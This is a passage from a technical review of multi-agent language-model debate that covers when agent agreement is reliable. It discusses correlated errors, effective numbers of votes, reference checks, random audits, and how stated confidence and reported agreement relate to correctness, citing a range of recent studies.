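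They then built a score from the record of the whole discussion, including how quickly the answers converged, how often the leading answer changed and whether a minority answer persisted. Its AUROC was 69.6 on MedQA, about two points above first-round agreement. On the medical questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its AUROC was 70.4, compared with 69.8 for first-round agreement. With this model, most of the useful information was already present before the discussion. The record also helps little when all eight samples share a mistake from the start, because there is no discussion to examine.

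### Agreement with fewer facts

Discussion could still be worthwhile if the agents pooled what they knew while reaching agreement. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Deliberative Illusion* on issues where people reasonably disagree, using 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 questions based on news articles.

The DelibTrace method breaks the background to each issue into short factual statements. GPT-5 marks a fact as critical if leaving it out could change how someone interprets or judges the issue. Each agent receives some of the facts and an initial position, yes or no. The agents talk for three rounds, and after each round a language model checks which facts still appear in their replies. A fact counts as surviving if at least one agent mentions it.

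Before discussion, the agents' replies contained almost all the critical facts. After three rounds of discussion, they had lost between 22 and 72 per cent of them, depending on the model, the type of issue and which agents could read one another's replies. With GPT-4.1, the agents' positions also moved closer together as the facts disappeared. On the news questions, agents running GPT-4.1 lost 67.8 per cent of the critical facts when every agent could read all the others' replies. They lost only 19.2 per cent over three rounds without interaction, so most of the loss came from the discussion rather than from repeatedly rewriting an answer.

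Some of this loss is ordinary summarising, but the facts that survived were more abstract than those that disappeared. GPT-5 judged that they would give a misleading picture of the issue in 64.5 per cent of the moral dilemmas and 58.4 per cent of the news questions. These figures depend on models as judges, and human annotators agreed with the labels for critical facts only about 77 per cent of the time.

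Wan and colleagues also gave a group of agents moral cases that a single model had judged correctly with the full background. The group's final judgement was wrong in 19.2 per cent of these cases. Lost facts may not explain all of the errors, because assigned positions and partial information could also have misled the agents.

Prompting agents to be stubborn preserved more disagreement but hardly changed how many facts remained in the discussion. On the news questions, a panel of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 retained 59.8 per cent of the critical facts, compared with 35.7 per cent for a panel of three GPT models. Diversity may explain little of this difference, since groups made up entirely of Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 agents retained even more.

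### Checking agreement against past debates

A developer who still wants to use agreement during a debate can check how reliable it was in earlier debates. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to decide after each round whether to answer, continue or send the question to a person.

Their system first runs debates on questions with known answers. After every round, it records the leading answer's share of the votes, its lead over the runner-up and whether it was right. For a new question, it finds the 128, 256 or 512 earlier debates that looked most similar at the same round and calculates how often their leading answers were right. It then subtracts one safety margin because those debates are not identical to the new one, and another because the sample is finite. If the result is high enough, the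 system gives the leading answer. Otherwise the agents keep debating, and any question still unresolved after the fourth round goes to a person.

The developer sets an error budget β, the largest share of all questions that the system may answer wrongly. The method divides it into three parts:

β = δ + α + ε.

Here δ allows for an overly optimistic estimate from the past debates, and ε allows for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. The rest of the budget is α, and the required accuracy is 1 − α. If the budget is 15 per cent, δ is 3 per cent and ε is 2 per cent, then α is 10 per cent, and the system answers only if the estimated accuracy is at least 90 per cent. Even with 512 past debates, the margin for a finite sample is about 8 points, so the leading answer must have been right in at least 98 per cent of them.

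Wang and colleagues tested debates between Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. On MMLU-Pro, with a 15 per cent error budget, the system answered 30 per cent of questions and got 98 per cent of those right. With a 10 per cent budget it answered none. Their main results use much looser budgets, such as 38 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where the system answered 71 per cent of questions with 94 per cent accuracy. But the agents' final answers were wrong on only about 16 per cent of all questions, so even a system that never deferred would have stayed within that budget.

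The guarantee also depends on new questions resembling the earlier ones, on large enough safety margins, and on plenty of data. On two harder benchmarks with only 546 and 756 questions, the system never answered when the budget was 30 per cent or less.

The tested version uses only the two numbers from the current round, though the method could in principle use a debate's full history, such as whether the leading answer had changed. Adding the runner-up's share and the entropy of the votes made the system answer fewer questions, because similar past debates became harder to find. Simpler rules with tuned thresholds were about as accurate, within 1.6 points, when they answered the same share of questions. The method's practical advantage is that a developer can choose an error budget before deployment and get a threshold from it, without searching for one on each task.

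## Agents that agree on a wrong answer

A gate that triggers debate only when agents disagree skips every question on which they all give the same wrong answer. Discussion can produce this kind of agreement, but agents often agree on a wrong answer before any discussion. In Hu and colleagues' test of Llama 3.1 8B, nearly half of the unanimous first answers were wrong. Debating those questions too would not have solved the problem, because debate made 18 correct answers wrong and corrected only 17 wrong ones.

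### When errors are not independent

Suppose three agents each get 20 per cent of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8 per cent of questions. On a four-option test with wrong answers spread evenly, they would pick the same wrong option in one in nine of those cases. A unanimity gate would then miss fewer than one error per thousand questions.

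Now suppose that all three agents get the same 5 per cent of questions wrong, and that each is independently wrong on 15.8 per cent of the rest. Each agent is still wrong on 20 per cent of questions overall, but all three are wrong together on 5.4 per cent, nearly seven times as many as if all their errors were independent. Adding agents would hardly help, since even ten of this kind would all be wrong on about 5 per cent of questions, compared with about one question in ten million for ten independent agents.

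*Error correlation*, written ρ, measures this dependence. Score each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. The correlation between two agents' scores is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same questions. In the example above it is 0.21. For two agents with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of questions that both get wrong as

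p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agents each get 20 per cent of questions wrong, they are both wrong on 4 per cent of questions when their errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0) and on 7.4 per cent when the correlation ρ is 0.21.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Correlated votes carry less information than the same number of independent votes. The *effective number of votes* expresses the loss. For n agents with an average error correlation of ρ, it is

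n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance by n, and a correlation of ρ between votes multiplies the result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. The effective number is the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied this to language models that judge which of two replies is better. They made ten judges by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two prompts. The average error correlation was 0.206, so the ten judges carry as much information as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206), or about 3.5, independent ones. As more judges with this correlation are added, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.9, so no number of them would carry as much information as five independent ones.

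Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, got a lower figure from nine larger models made by seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they gave the same wrong label. A disagreement gate would trigger debate on the other 22.

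Unanimous verdicts were right 90.9 per cent of the time. If judges this accurate had erred independently, the figure would have been 99.99 per cent. Some of the wrong verdicts are debatable, though, because the correct label was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

### More accurate models share more errors

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes. It uses published answers to multiple-choice questions from two leaderboards to measure how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong. Among 71 models on Helm, they did so 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if models chose wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

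When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate, even after the researchers accounted for whether they came from the same company. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement, compared with 2.2 points for sharing a company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company had the larger association, at 6.6 points compared with 1.4 for accuracy.

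Hossain and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 frontier models. The table shows results for 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench, a test of how well models judge replies.

| Judges | Average accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open-weight models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 |
| Three Gemini models | 87 | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2 |
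| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 |
| All six frontier models | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 |
| Six frontier and five open-weight models | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 |

GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three different companies, but their three votes count as only 1.4 independent votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their majority vote is still the most accurate in the table, which is why Hossain and colleagues warn against using the effective number of independent votes to predict accuracy. That number measures how much the extra votes add to the first, which may be little even when all the judges are excellent.

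Faulty answer keys may explain part of the pattern. If any reference answer were wrong, three perfect judges would have an error correlation of 1, because all three would be marked wrong on exactly the mislabelled items. The more accurate the models, the larger the share of their remaining errors that could come from the key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports that on 134 of the 1,500 questions in MMStar, a test about images, every readable answer from a panel of three models was the same and contradicted the key. The paper treats these questions as candidates for human review, since either the models or the key could be wrong.

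### The co-failure ceiling

With three or more agents, pairwise correlations no longer determine how often all of them are wrong together. For example, if three agents are each wrong on 20 per cent of questions and the errors of every pair are uncorrelated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from 0 to 4 per cent of questions.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, therefore directly measured the joint failure rate, the share β of questions that every model gets wrong. A method that returns one of the models' own answers can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions, because it has no right answer to choose on the rest. This *co-failure ceiling* applies to voting and to routing, which picks one model for each question. A debate can exceed it only if an agent comes up with a right answer that no agent gave at first.

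Chen ran 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems, or 5.2 per cent, so choosing among their answers could score at most 94.8 per cent. The best single model scored 83.6 per cent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 would fail on only about 2 per cent of problems. The 5.2 per cent figure is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 joint failures, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent.

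Question format had a large effect on how often every model was wrong. When 52 models answered 130 multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, at least one model got each question right. Chen then removed the options from 79 GPQA questions and had models write their own answers, which a panel of five language models graded. On 10 of the 79, every model was wrong, although at least one had answered each of those questions correctly in multiple-choice form. With four options and dozens of models, at least one model will usually pick the right option, if only by guessing.

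β is not the share of errors that a gate misses. If all the agents are wrong but give different answers, the gate still starts a debate, and this is more likely when they write free answers. On the other hand, a panel of three will all be wrong more often than a pool of 67 that includes them. A developer needs to measure how often the actual panel gives the same wrong answer.

### Why samples from one model agree

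Many gates use several samples from a single model, and these can agree on a wrong answer without influencing one another. Suppose a model picks the wrong option, B, 85 per cent of the time on a question. Five independent samples will all be B 44 per cent of the time, and B will win the vote 97 per cent of the time.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports data from 53 graduate students, who each drew 50 samples per question from versions of GPT-4.1. On GPQA, the full GPT-4.1 model reached at least 80 per cent agreement in 77 per cent of cases, and 48 per cent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level in 62 per cent of cases, and 36 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong. The larger model was more consistent but not more reliable, since the two models' majority answers were about equally accurate overall.

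GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, but a small check on newer Claude models gave a similar result. With ten samples on each of 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80 per cent agreement more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus's high-agreement answers were wrong 36 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for Sonnet. Ding notes that some GPQA questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, which would inflate these error rates.

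Zhang and colleagues reanalysed Ding's GPT-4.1 data to find out what produces a wrong consensus. Their method compares real votes with simulated ones:

1. Take a set of 50 samples in which the most common answer is wrong, and record the share of samples that gave it.
2. Use other sets of samples for the same question to estimate how often the model is right and which wrong answers it prefers.
3. Simulate sets of independent samples with those probabilities, keep the sets in which a wrong answer wins, and calculate the average share for the winner.
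4. Divide the simulated average by the real one.

A ratio near 1 means that the question's difficulty and its attractive wrong answers are enough to produce the observed agreement. They ran a second simulation, with wrong answers spread evenly, to measure how much agreement comes from difficulty alone. The table gives the share of the real agreement that each simulation reproduces, as ranges over four combinations of model and prompt.

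| Test | Difficulty alone | Difficulty and preferred wrong answers | Left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (four options) | 43–55% | 81–93% | 7–19% |
| AIME (competition mathematics, free answers) | 34–44% | 59–78% | 22–41% |

On GPQA, difficulty accounts for about half of the agreement, and attractive wrong options account for most of the rest. More of the agreement on AIME remains unexplained. Samples in the same set may share something that other sets lack, and the prompt is an obvious candidate because each student wrote their own. A simulation that let the model's preferences vary between sets produced more than enough agreement to account for what remained on AIME.

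Zhang and colleagues then sampled five open-weight models with one fixed procedure, and the ratio was close to 1 for every model on both tests. This fits the explanation based on prompts but does not confirm it, because the models changed along with the procedure. The method also cannot show why a model tends to give a particular wrong answer, though flawed training data is one possible cause.

When a model usually gives the same wrong answer, a gate that takes more samples from the same prompt will mostly get that answer again. Changing the prompt can expose some of these errors, as it did in Chejarla's tests. When Ding shuffled the answer options on 48 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1's majority answer had the same content in all three orderings on only 56 per cent of them, so some of the original agreement depended on the order of the options.

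### Mixed panels

Agents built on different models should be less likely to make the same mistakes. HCP-MAD, a debate system described later, compares answers from two different models for this reason. In Nguyen and colleagues' test on Vietnamese medical questions, a mixed-model panel agreed on a wrong answer in its first vote on 5.4 per cent of questions, compared with 14.6 per cent for three copies of Qwen3-32B. The mixed panel also split more than twice as often, which left more disagreements to resolve. Its weakest member may have caused many of the extra splits.

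Different models can make the same mistake. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option. If each model had kept its overall pattern of wrong letters but chosen independently of the other, they would have matched on about five questions on average.

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, reduces shared mistakes about whether a claim is true. They read each model's judgement with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. With one type of probe, mixing families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. It ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual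 pairs, partly because it depends as much on each model's own error rate as on the correlation between their errors. Testing a few candidate pairs on labelled questions is therefore a better way to choose a pair than picking models from different companies.

Mixing in weaker models can also make the vote worse. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every combination of three models from pools of 20 to 30. The majority vote was more accurate than the best member in 10 per cent of combinations on MMLU-Pro, 5 per cent on TruthfulQA and 0.6 per cent on MuSiQue. Mixing works better when the members are about equally good. In one such test by Chen, three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points on MMLU-Pro. The gain on MATH-500 was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

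These comparisons are about voting. In a gate, a weaker model can be useful even if its answer never wins, because its disagreement can start a debate. But a weak model that disagrees at random mostly causes needless debates.

### Checking agreed answers against a reference

Another remedy is to check agreed answers against a source that does not depend on the agents' memory. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small open-weight models that judged whether short factual claims were true. Half the claims were correct, and the other half contained an altered number. When a claim was selected for checking, the same models judged it again with a trusted passage to consult. The table gives averages for test sets of 300 claims.

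| Claims checked | False claims accepted (%) | True claims accepted (%) | Extra model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.7 | 58.1 | 0 |
| Those on which the judges disagreed | 20.1 | 76.2 | 420 |
| Those that the majority accepted | 0 | 58.1 | 454 |
| All | 0 | 100 | 900 |

Checking only disagreements missed every false claim that the agents unanimously accepted, and these were 20.1 per cent of all false claims. Checking every claim the majority accepted removed these errors with about the same number of calls, but it never reconsidered rejected claims, so 42 per cent of true claims stayed rejected. Checking all claims gave the best results but took about twice as many calls.

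JuryProbe also has a rule for when to check accepted claims. It tests the panel on labelled false claims and turns checking on if the judges' errors are correlated and all three fail together more often than independent judges would. With the altered numbers, the three judges failed together 3.1 times as often as independent judges would. The rule makes one decision for the whole panel, so when checking is on, every accepted claim gets checked.

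The perfect scores depend on having a passage that directly contradicts each false claim. In a harder test, a simple search engine looked for evidence on scientific claims. With one retrieved sentence per claim, checking reduced false acceptances from 21.1 to 1.6 per cent, but true acceptances also fell, from 59.5 to 29.5 per cent, because the judges rejected true claims when the search had not found support for them.

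Zhou and Lin estimate that the model calls cost about a thousandth of a cent per claim, so the main expense is obtaining the references. They estimate that checking accepted claims pays off if a reference costs less than 16 to 42 per cent of the damage done by a false acceptance, depending on the type of claim. If references are cheap, it makes more sense to give them to the agents from the start.

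Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. In the researchers' tests, up to 37 per cent of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 11 per cent were. The check misses a shared error when both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

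### Searching for evidence against a consensus

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues look for reasons to doubt a unanimous answer. When their system ran Qwen3-8B on MedQA, the first eight samples all agreed on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong. On MedXpertQA, a much harder medical test, 79 per cent of the unanimous answers were wrong.

For each unanimous answer, the model writes search queries meant to find support for the other options. The system retrieves medical documents and has the model answer eight more times with those documents in the prompt. It tells the model to play devil's advocate but allows it to keep its answer. Across three medical tests, the majority answer changed in 14.0 to 26.5 per cent of cases when the original was wrong and in 3.3 to 5.5 per cent when it was right.

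The retrieved evidence accounted for almost all of these changes. The devil's advocate instruction alone changed none of the 746 MedQA answers, and irrelevant documents changed 1 per cent of the wrong ones. Relevant documents with a neutral instruction changed 12.0 per cent of the wrong answers and 3.6 per cent of the right ones.

Right answers are much more common, however, so those last rates mean that about 12 wrong answers and about 23 right ones changed. Replacing the original answer whenever the vote changes would probably do more harm than good. A change is more useful as a reason to start a debate or ask a person, because about a third of the changed answers had originally been wrong, compared with 13 per cent of all the unanimous ones. This trigger would still miss the other 88 wrong answers, which did not change after the search.

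The rates also depend heavily on the model. Llama-3.1-8B changed 54.2 per cent of its wrong answers but also up to 28.3 per cent of its right ones. All the tested models had about eight billion parameters, so it is unclear how larger models would respond.

Wang and colleagues combined the number of samples that kept their answer with a measure of whether the eight original explanations supported one another. They used the combined score to decide which unanimous MedQA answers to give and which to withhold. With the allowed error rate set at 15 per cent, the system gave 55 per cent of the answers, and 9.0 per cent of those were wrong. If it had given all of them, 13.4 per cent would have been wrong.

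Running this check on every agreed answer takes a lot of time and computation. On MedQA it took a median of 114 seconds and 4,381 generated tokens per question, compared with 72 seconds to produce the original answers. It also adds computation on the questions where a disagreement gate was supposed to save it.

### Auditing a random share of agreed answers

A cheaper option is to have people check a random sample of unanimous answers. This estimates how often unanimous answers are wrong, whatever the cause. If reviewers find 13 errors in 100 answers, the true rate is probably between 7 and 21 per cent. If they find none, it could still be as high as 3.6 per cent. The sample has to be random, because the error rate among answers that look suspicious is a poor guide to the rate among the rest.

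Auditing 5 per cent of agreed answers will catch only about 5 per cent of the errors among them, so an audit is mainly useful for deciding whether unanimity is reliable enough for a particular task or whether the system needs one of the more expensive checks. If the developer also runs a debate on each audited question, they can estimate how many wrong answers debate would correct, and how many right answers it would corrupt, if the gate let agreed questions through.

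Audits need repeating when the questions change. Zhou and Lin started with a type of false claim for which their rule left checking off, then gradually replaced those claims with other types. Without a new labelled sample, checking stayed off while the share of false claims accepted rose as high as 42.9 per cent. With a new sample of 190 claims, the rule turned checking on in all ten trials once the replacement was complete. When only a tenth of the false claims had been replaced, it did so in three to nine of the ten trials, depending on the new type of false claim.

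## What models report about their own confidence and disagreement

A gate can use an agent's own judgement instead of comparing answers. This might be a judgement of how likely its answer is to be right, how hard the question is, whether it agrees with a peer, or whether it needs help. In recent tests, many models were good at ranking their own answers by how likely they were to be right. Their reports of agreement poorly predicted whether they would change an answer, and some models were much readier to ask for help than others.

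### Stated confidence and token confidence

*Stated confidence* is the certainty a model reports when asked, such as "80 per cent". *Token confidence* is calculated from the probabilities the model gave the tokens in its answer, often as their geometric mean, so that an answer does not score lower just for being long. For example, two tokens with probabilities of 90 and 40 per cent give a token confidence of √(0.9 × 0.4), or 60 per cent. Any model can state its confidence, but companies often withhold the token probabilities of their best models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a model can be well calibrated on one kind of confidence but not the other.

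Studies disagree about whether token confidence or stated confidence is better. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, found one reason: token confidence depends heavily on the text before the answer. They collected answers from five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then measured each answer's token confidence after different prompts, keeping the answer and its stated confidence fixed.

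Token confidence had an average AUROC of 56.8 when the prompt contained only the question, and 75.7 with the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and a probability. Stated confidence scored 70.2, so whether it beat token confidence depended on the prompt. Average token confidence also rose from 15 per cent with the question alone to 73 per cent with the original prompt, so a threshold chosen with one prompt may be useless with another. The effect on ranking was much smaller when the models picked from listed options.

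### Why calibrated confidence can rank answers poorly

Calibration is measured over groups of answers, but a gate has to decide about each answer separately. The usual measure, *expected calibration error*, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right and reports 80 per cent confidence every time. Its expected calibration error is zero, but its AUROC is 50 because right and wrong answers get the same score. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this case as a reason to report AUROC as well as calibration.

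A model that varies its confidence can have a milder form of the same problem. Suppose it reports 90 per cent confidence on 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 70 per cent on another 100, of which 70 are right. Calibration is again perfect, but the AUROC is 66. A gate that sends every answer below 80 per cent to debate would catch 30 of the 40 wrong answers, but it would also send 70 right ones.

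Overconfidence in one subject can also cancel out underconfidence in another. If a model reports 80 per cent confidence on every question but gets 95 per cent right in history and 65 per cent in law, it looks perfectly calibrated on a test with equal numbers of each. A gate based on reported confidence would treat the two subjects alike, although the law answers are seven times as likely to be wrong.

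Poor calibration does less harm to a gate if the model's confidence scores usually rank correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026), the model Microsoft-Decision-1 had an expected calibration error of 33 percentage points but an AUROC of 81. A developer can allow for consistent overconfidence by raising the threshold, but no threshold can separate answers that have the same score.

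### How well recent models rank their answers

The best results for stated confidence come from *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), which compares it with agreement among ten samples from the same model. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Model | Stated confidence | Agreement among ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 80.9 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 81.4 | 78.6 |
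| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1 | 74.9 |

Stated confidence ranked answers better for three of the four models, without requiring ten answers. It also beat a form of token confidence, the probability a model gives to the word "true" when asked whether its answer is right. Token confidence scored 69.7 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.5 with Qwen3.5.

Other comparisons favour token confidence. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) tested seven models on a version of MMLU in African languages and English. Token confidence ranked answers better than stated confidence in both. It was also better calibrated in the African languages, with an expected calibration error of 43 points compared with 56 for stated confidence.

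Scores can also vary widely within one company's models. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports AUROCs for stated confidence of 92 for GPT-5, 87 for GPT-4.1 nano, 79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 64 for GPT-5 nano. Each model answered only 108 questions, and the first three made four to six errors each, so their scores are very rough. GPT-5.5 made no errors, so its AUROC can't be calculated.

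High confidence on wrong answers is still common in frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question-answering agents from six companies. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged about 98 per cent, but about 82 per cent of its answers were right. Across all six companies, 72 per cent of the wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80. A gate that starts a debate only when stated confidence is below 80 would have missed them. Almost all of GPT-5.6 Sol's scores were between 90 and 100, so a gate for that model would need a threshold in that range. Scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 were more widely spread.

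ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, measured stated confidence in 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. They used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer given with 80 per cent confidence scores 0.04, and a wrong one scores 0.64. Guessing at random among four options and reporting 25 per cent confidence scores 0.1875 on average.

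Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, but five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and reporting their confidence honestly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, although it is one of the newer models. GPT-5 improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting, but scored slightly worse, 0.121, at high effort.

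A Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration, so it does not show how well a gate based on these reports would work. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unanswerable without local information, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Most questions that reach a gate probably don't require such information.

### Predicting which questions are hard

A model can rate a question's difficulty before trying to answer it, which would let a gate choose a procedure from the start. The evidence that these ratings are reliable is weak. In Nguyen and colleagues' medical study, difficulty ratings were close to chance at identifying wrong answers.

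In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of resolving open conjectures in geometric analysis. Across 87 problems, its average forecast was 62 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10 per cent. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by forecasting 50 per cent every time.

The forecasts were still informative, with an AUROC of 71. The model solved 6 of the 26 problems it had given at least a 70 per cent chance, and 3 of the other 61. Someone with limited computing time would do better to start with the 26. But these rates are imprecise because there were only nine successes, and research conjectures differ greatly from the exam questions in most debate studies. The model often seems to have been overconfident because it had found a plausible way to simplify a problem but not a full proof.

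### Confidence during a debate

Stated confidence tends to rise during a debate, even when the agents hear good reasons for doubt. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) placed models on opposite sides of an argument and asked each to estimate its chance of winning. When different models debated each other, the average estimate rose from 72.9 per cent after the opening speeches to 83.3 per cent after the closing ones. Only one side can win, so the average should have been 50 per cent throughout.

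When models debated copies of themselves, their average estimate of their chance of winning rose from 64.1 to 75.2 per cent. When told that this chance was 50 per cent, they still raised their estimates, but by less, from 50 to 57.1 per cent. These models had to defend an assigned side, which may encourage more overconfidence than a joint search for the right answer.

*CRAwDAD* (2025) found similar behaviour when two models debated questions about cause and effect and tried to agree. A model that changed its answer usually became much more confident, and one that defended its answer did not become less confident. Neither model reported confidence below 60 per cent. In 577 cases, the first model gave a wrong answer with more than 90 per cent confidence and the debate corrected it. A gate that skipped debate when confidence was above 90 per cent would have left all of those errors uncorrected.

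An agent's confidence in a peer's answer may not help much either. Kim and Kang gave models an answer from another source and asked how likely it was to be right. On average, the models gave correct answers only 5.6 points more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answers to the same questions. They rated the wrong answer higher in 22 per cent of pairs. They also gave the standard form of a correct answer 11.4 points more than an accepted alternative, such as a different spelling of a name.

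Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026), in *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, tested whether confidence after a debate is more useful than confidence before it. They ran one exchange between pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, discarded the least confident answers step by step, and calculated the average accuracy of those that remained. When answers were ranked by stated confidence, this average was 1.5 to 8.4 points lower after debate than for the better single agent on four tests, and 8.4 points higher on MMLU. Debate also made the answers less accurate on the same four tests and more accurate on MMLU, so the change does not come from confidence alone.

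Combining two agents' confidence creates another problem. If two agents give the same answer and their evidence is independent, their confidence scores c₁ and c₂ combine to

c₁c₂ / (c₁c₂ + (1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)).

If their evidence were independent, two agents that are each 80 per cent confident in an answer would be 94 per cent confident together. But agents often repeat the same evidence, especially after reading each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiplied the combined log-odds by a factor fitted to questions with known answers. The median factor was 0.65, which reduces 94 per cent to 86. In 118 of 120 settings the best factor was below 1, so treating the agents as independent almost always overstated the confidence.

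They also let an agent keep its original answer unless its confidence had risen by more than a fitted amount. Combining the resulting answers and confidence scores separated right from wrong answers better than debating only when the agents disagreed. The median gain in average accuracy was 2.2 points with stated confidence. This method requires a debate on every question, so it makes better use of a debate's results but doesn't help decide whether to start one.

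### Reported agreement with a peer

A gate could ask agents whether they agree and start or continue a debate if they say they do not. Qian tested what such reports mean using 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. The questions were multiple-choice and had no correct answers.

Qian used three kinds of three-member committee. One had three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, another had three different GPT-5.6 models (Luna, Terra and Sol), and the third mixed GPT-5.6 Terra with two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling. The agents debated in pairs or as a group of three. Each agent first independently chose an option and explained its position. In every later turn it replied to a peer, rated its agreement with the peer's message on a four-step scale, and gave its current option and position. The other agents saw only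 the reply.

The instructions for each turn were friendly (look for common ground), hostile (test each position and do not agree without a good reason) or neutral. Qian then took five measurements from the same debates:

1. the agreement label that the agent gave its own reply
2. the agreement that an outside model found in the text of the reply
3. whether the agent's option or written conclusion had changed since its previous turn
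4. how far the probabilities behind its position had moved
5. whether its last position differed from its initial one.

The table gives results for debates between two agents, in per cent.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Strong agreement, neutral | Strong agreement, hostile | Labels matched by outside model | Turns that changed the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3 | 87.3 | 16.7 | 91.3 | 4.1 |
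| Same family | 81.0 | 69.7 | 19.3 | 89.4 | 5.2 |
| Mixed | 70.7 | 66.7 | 9.7 | 82.2 | 4.8 |

When the three-agent debates are included, 70.7 to 96.3 per cent of replies reported strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 per cent under hostile ones. A gate that relied on these labels would mostly measure the effect of its own prompt. Only nine of 7,797 replies reported strong disagreement, so hostile instructions rarely produced open conflict. Under hostile instructions, copies of the same model usually moved to "leaning agree", while pairs of different models chose "leaning disagree" in 43.7 per cent of replies.

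The agents' labels usually matched what they wrote. The outside model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, labelled each reply without seeing the agent's label or the tone instruction, and chose the same label 81.8 to 92.2 per cent of the time. It confirmed nearly all reports of strong agreement but matched the agents' labels less often in the middle of the scale, where it labelled 19 to 28 per cent of "leaning agree" replies as strong agreement.

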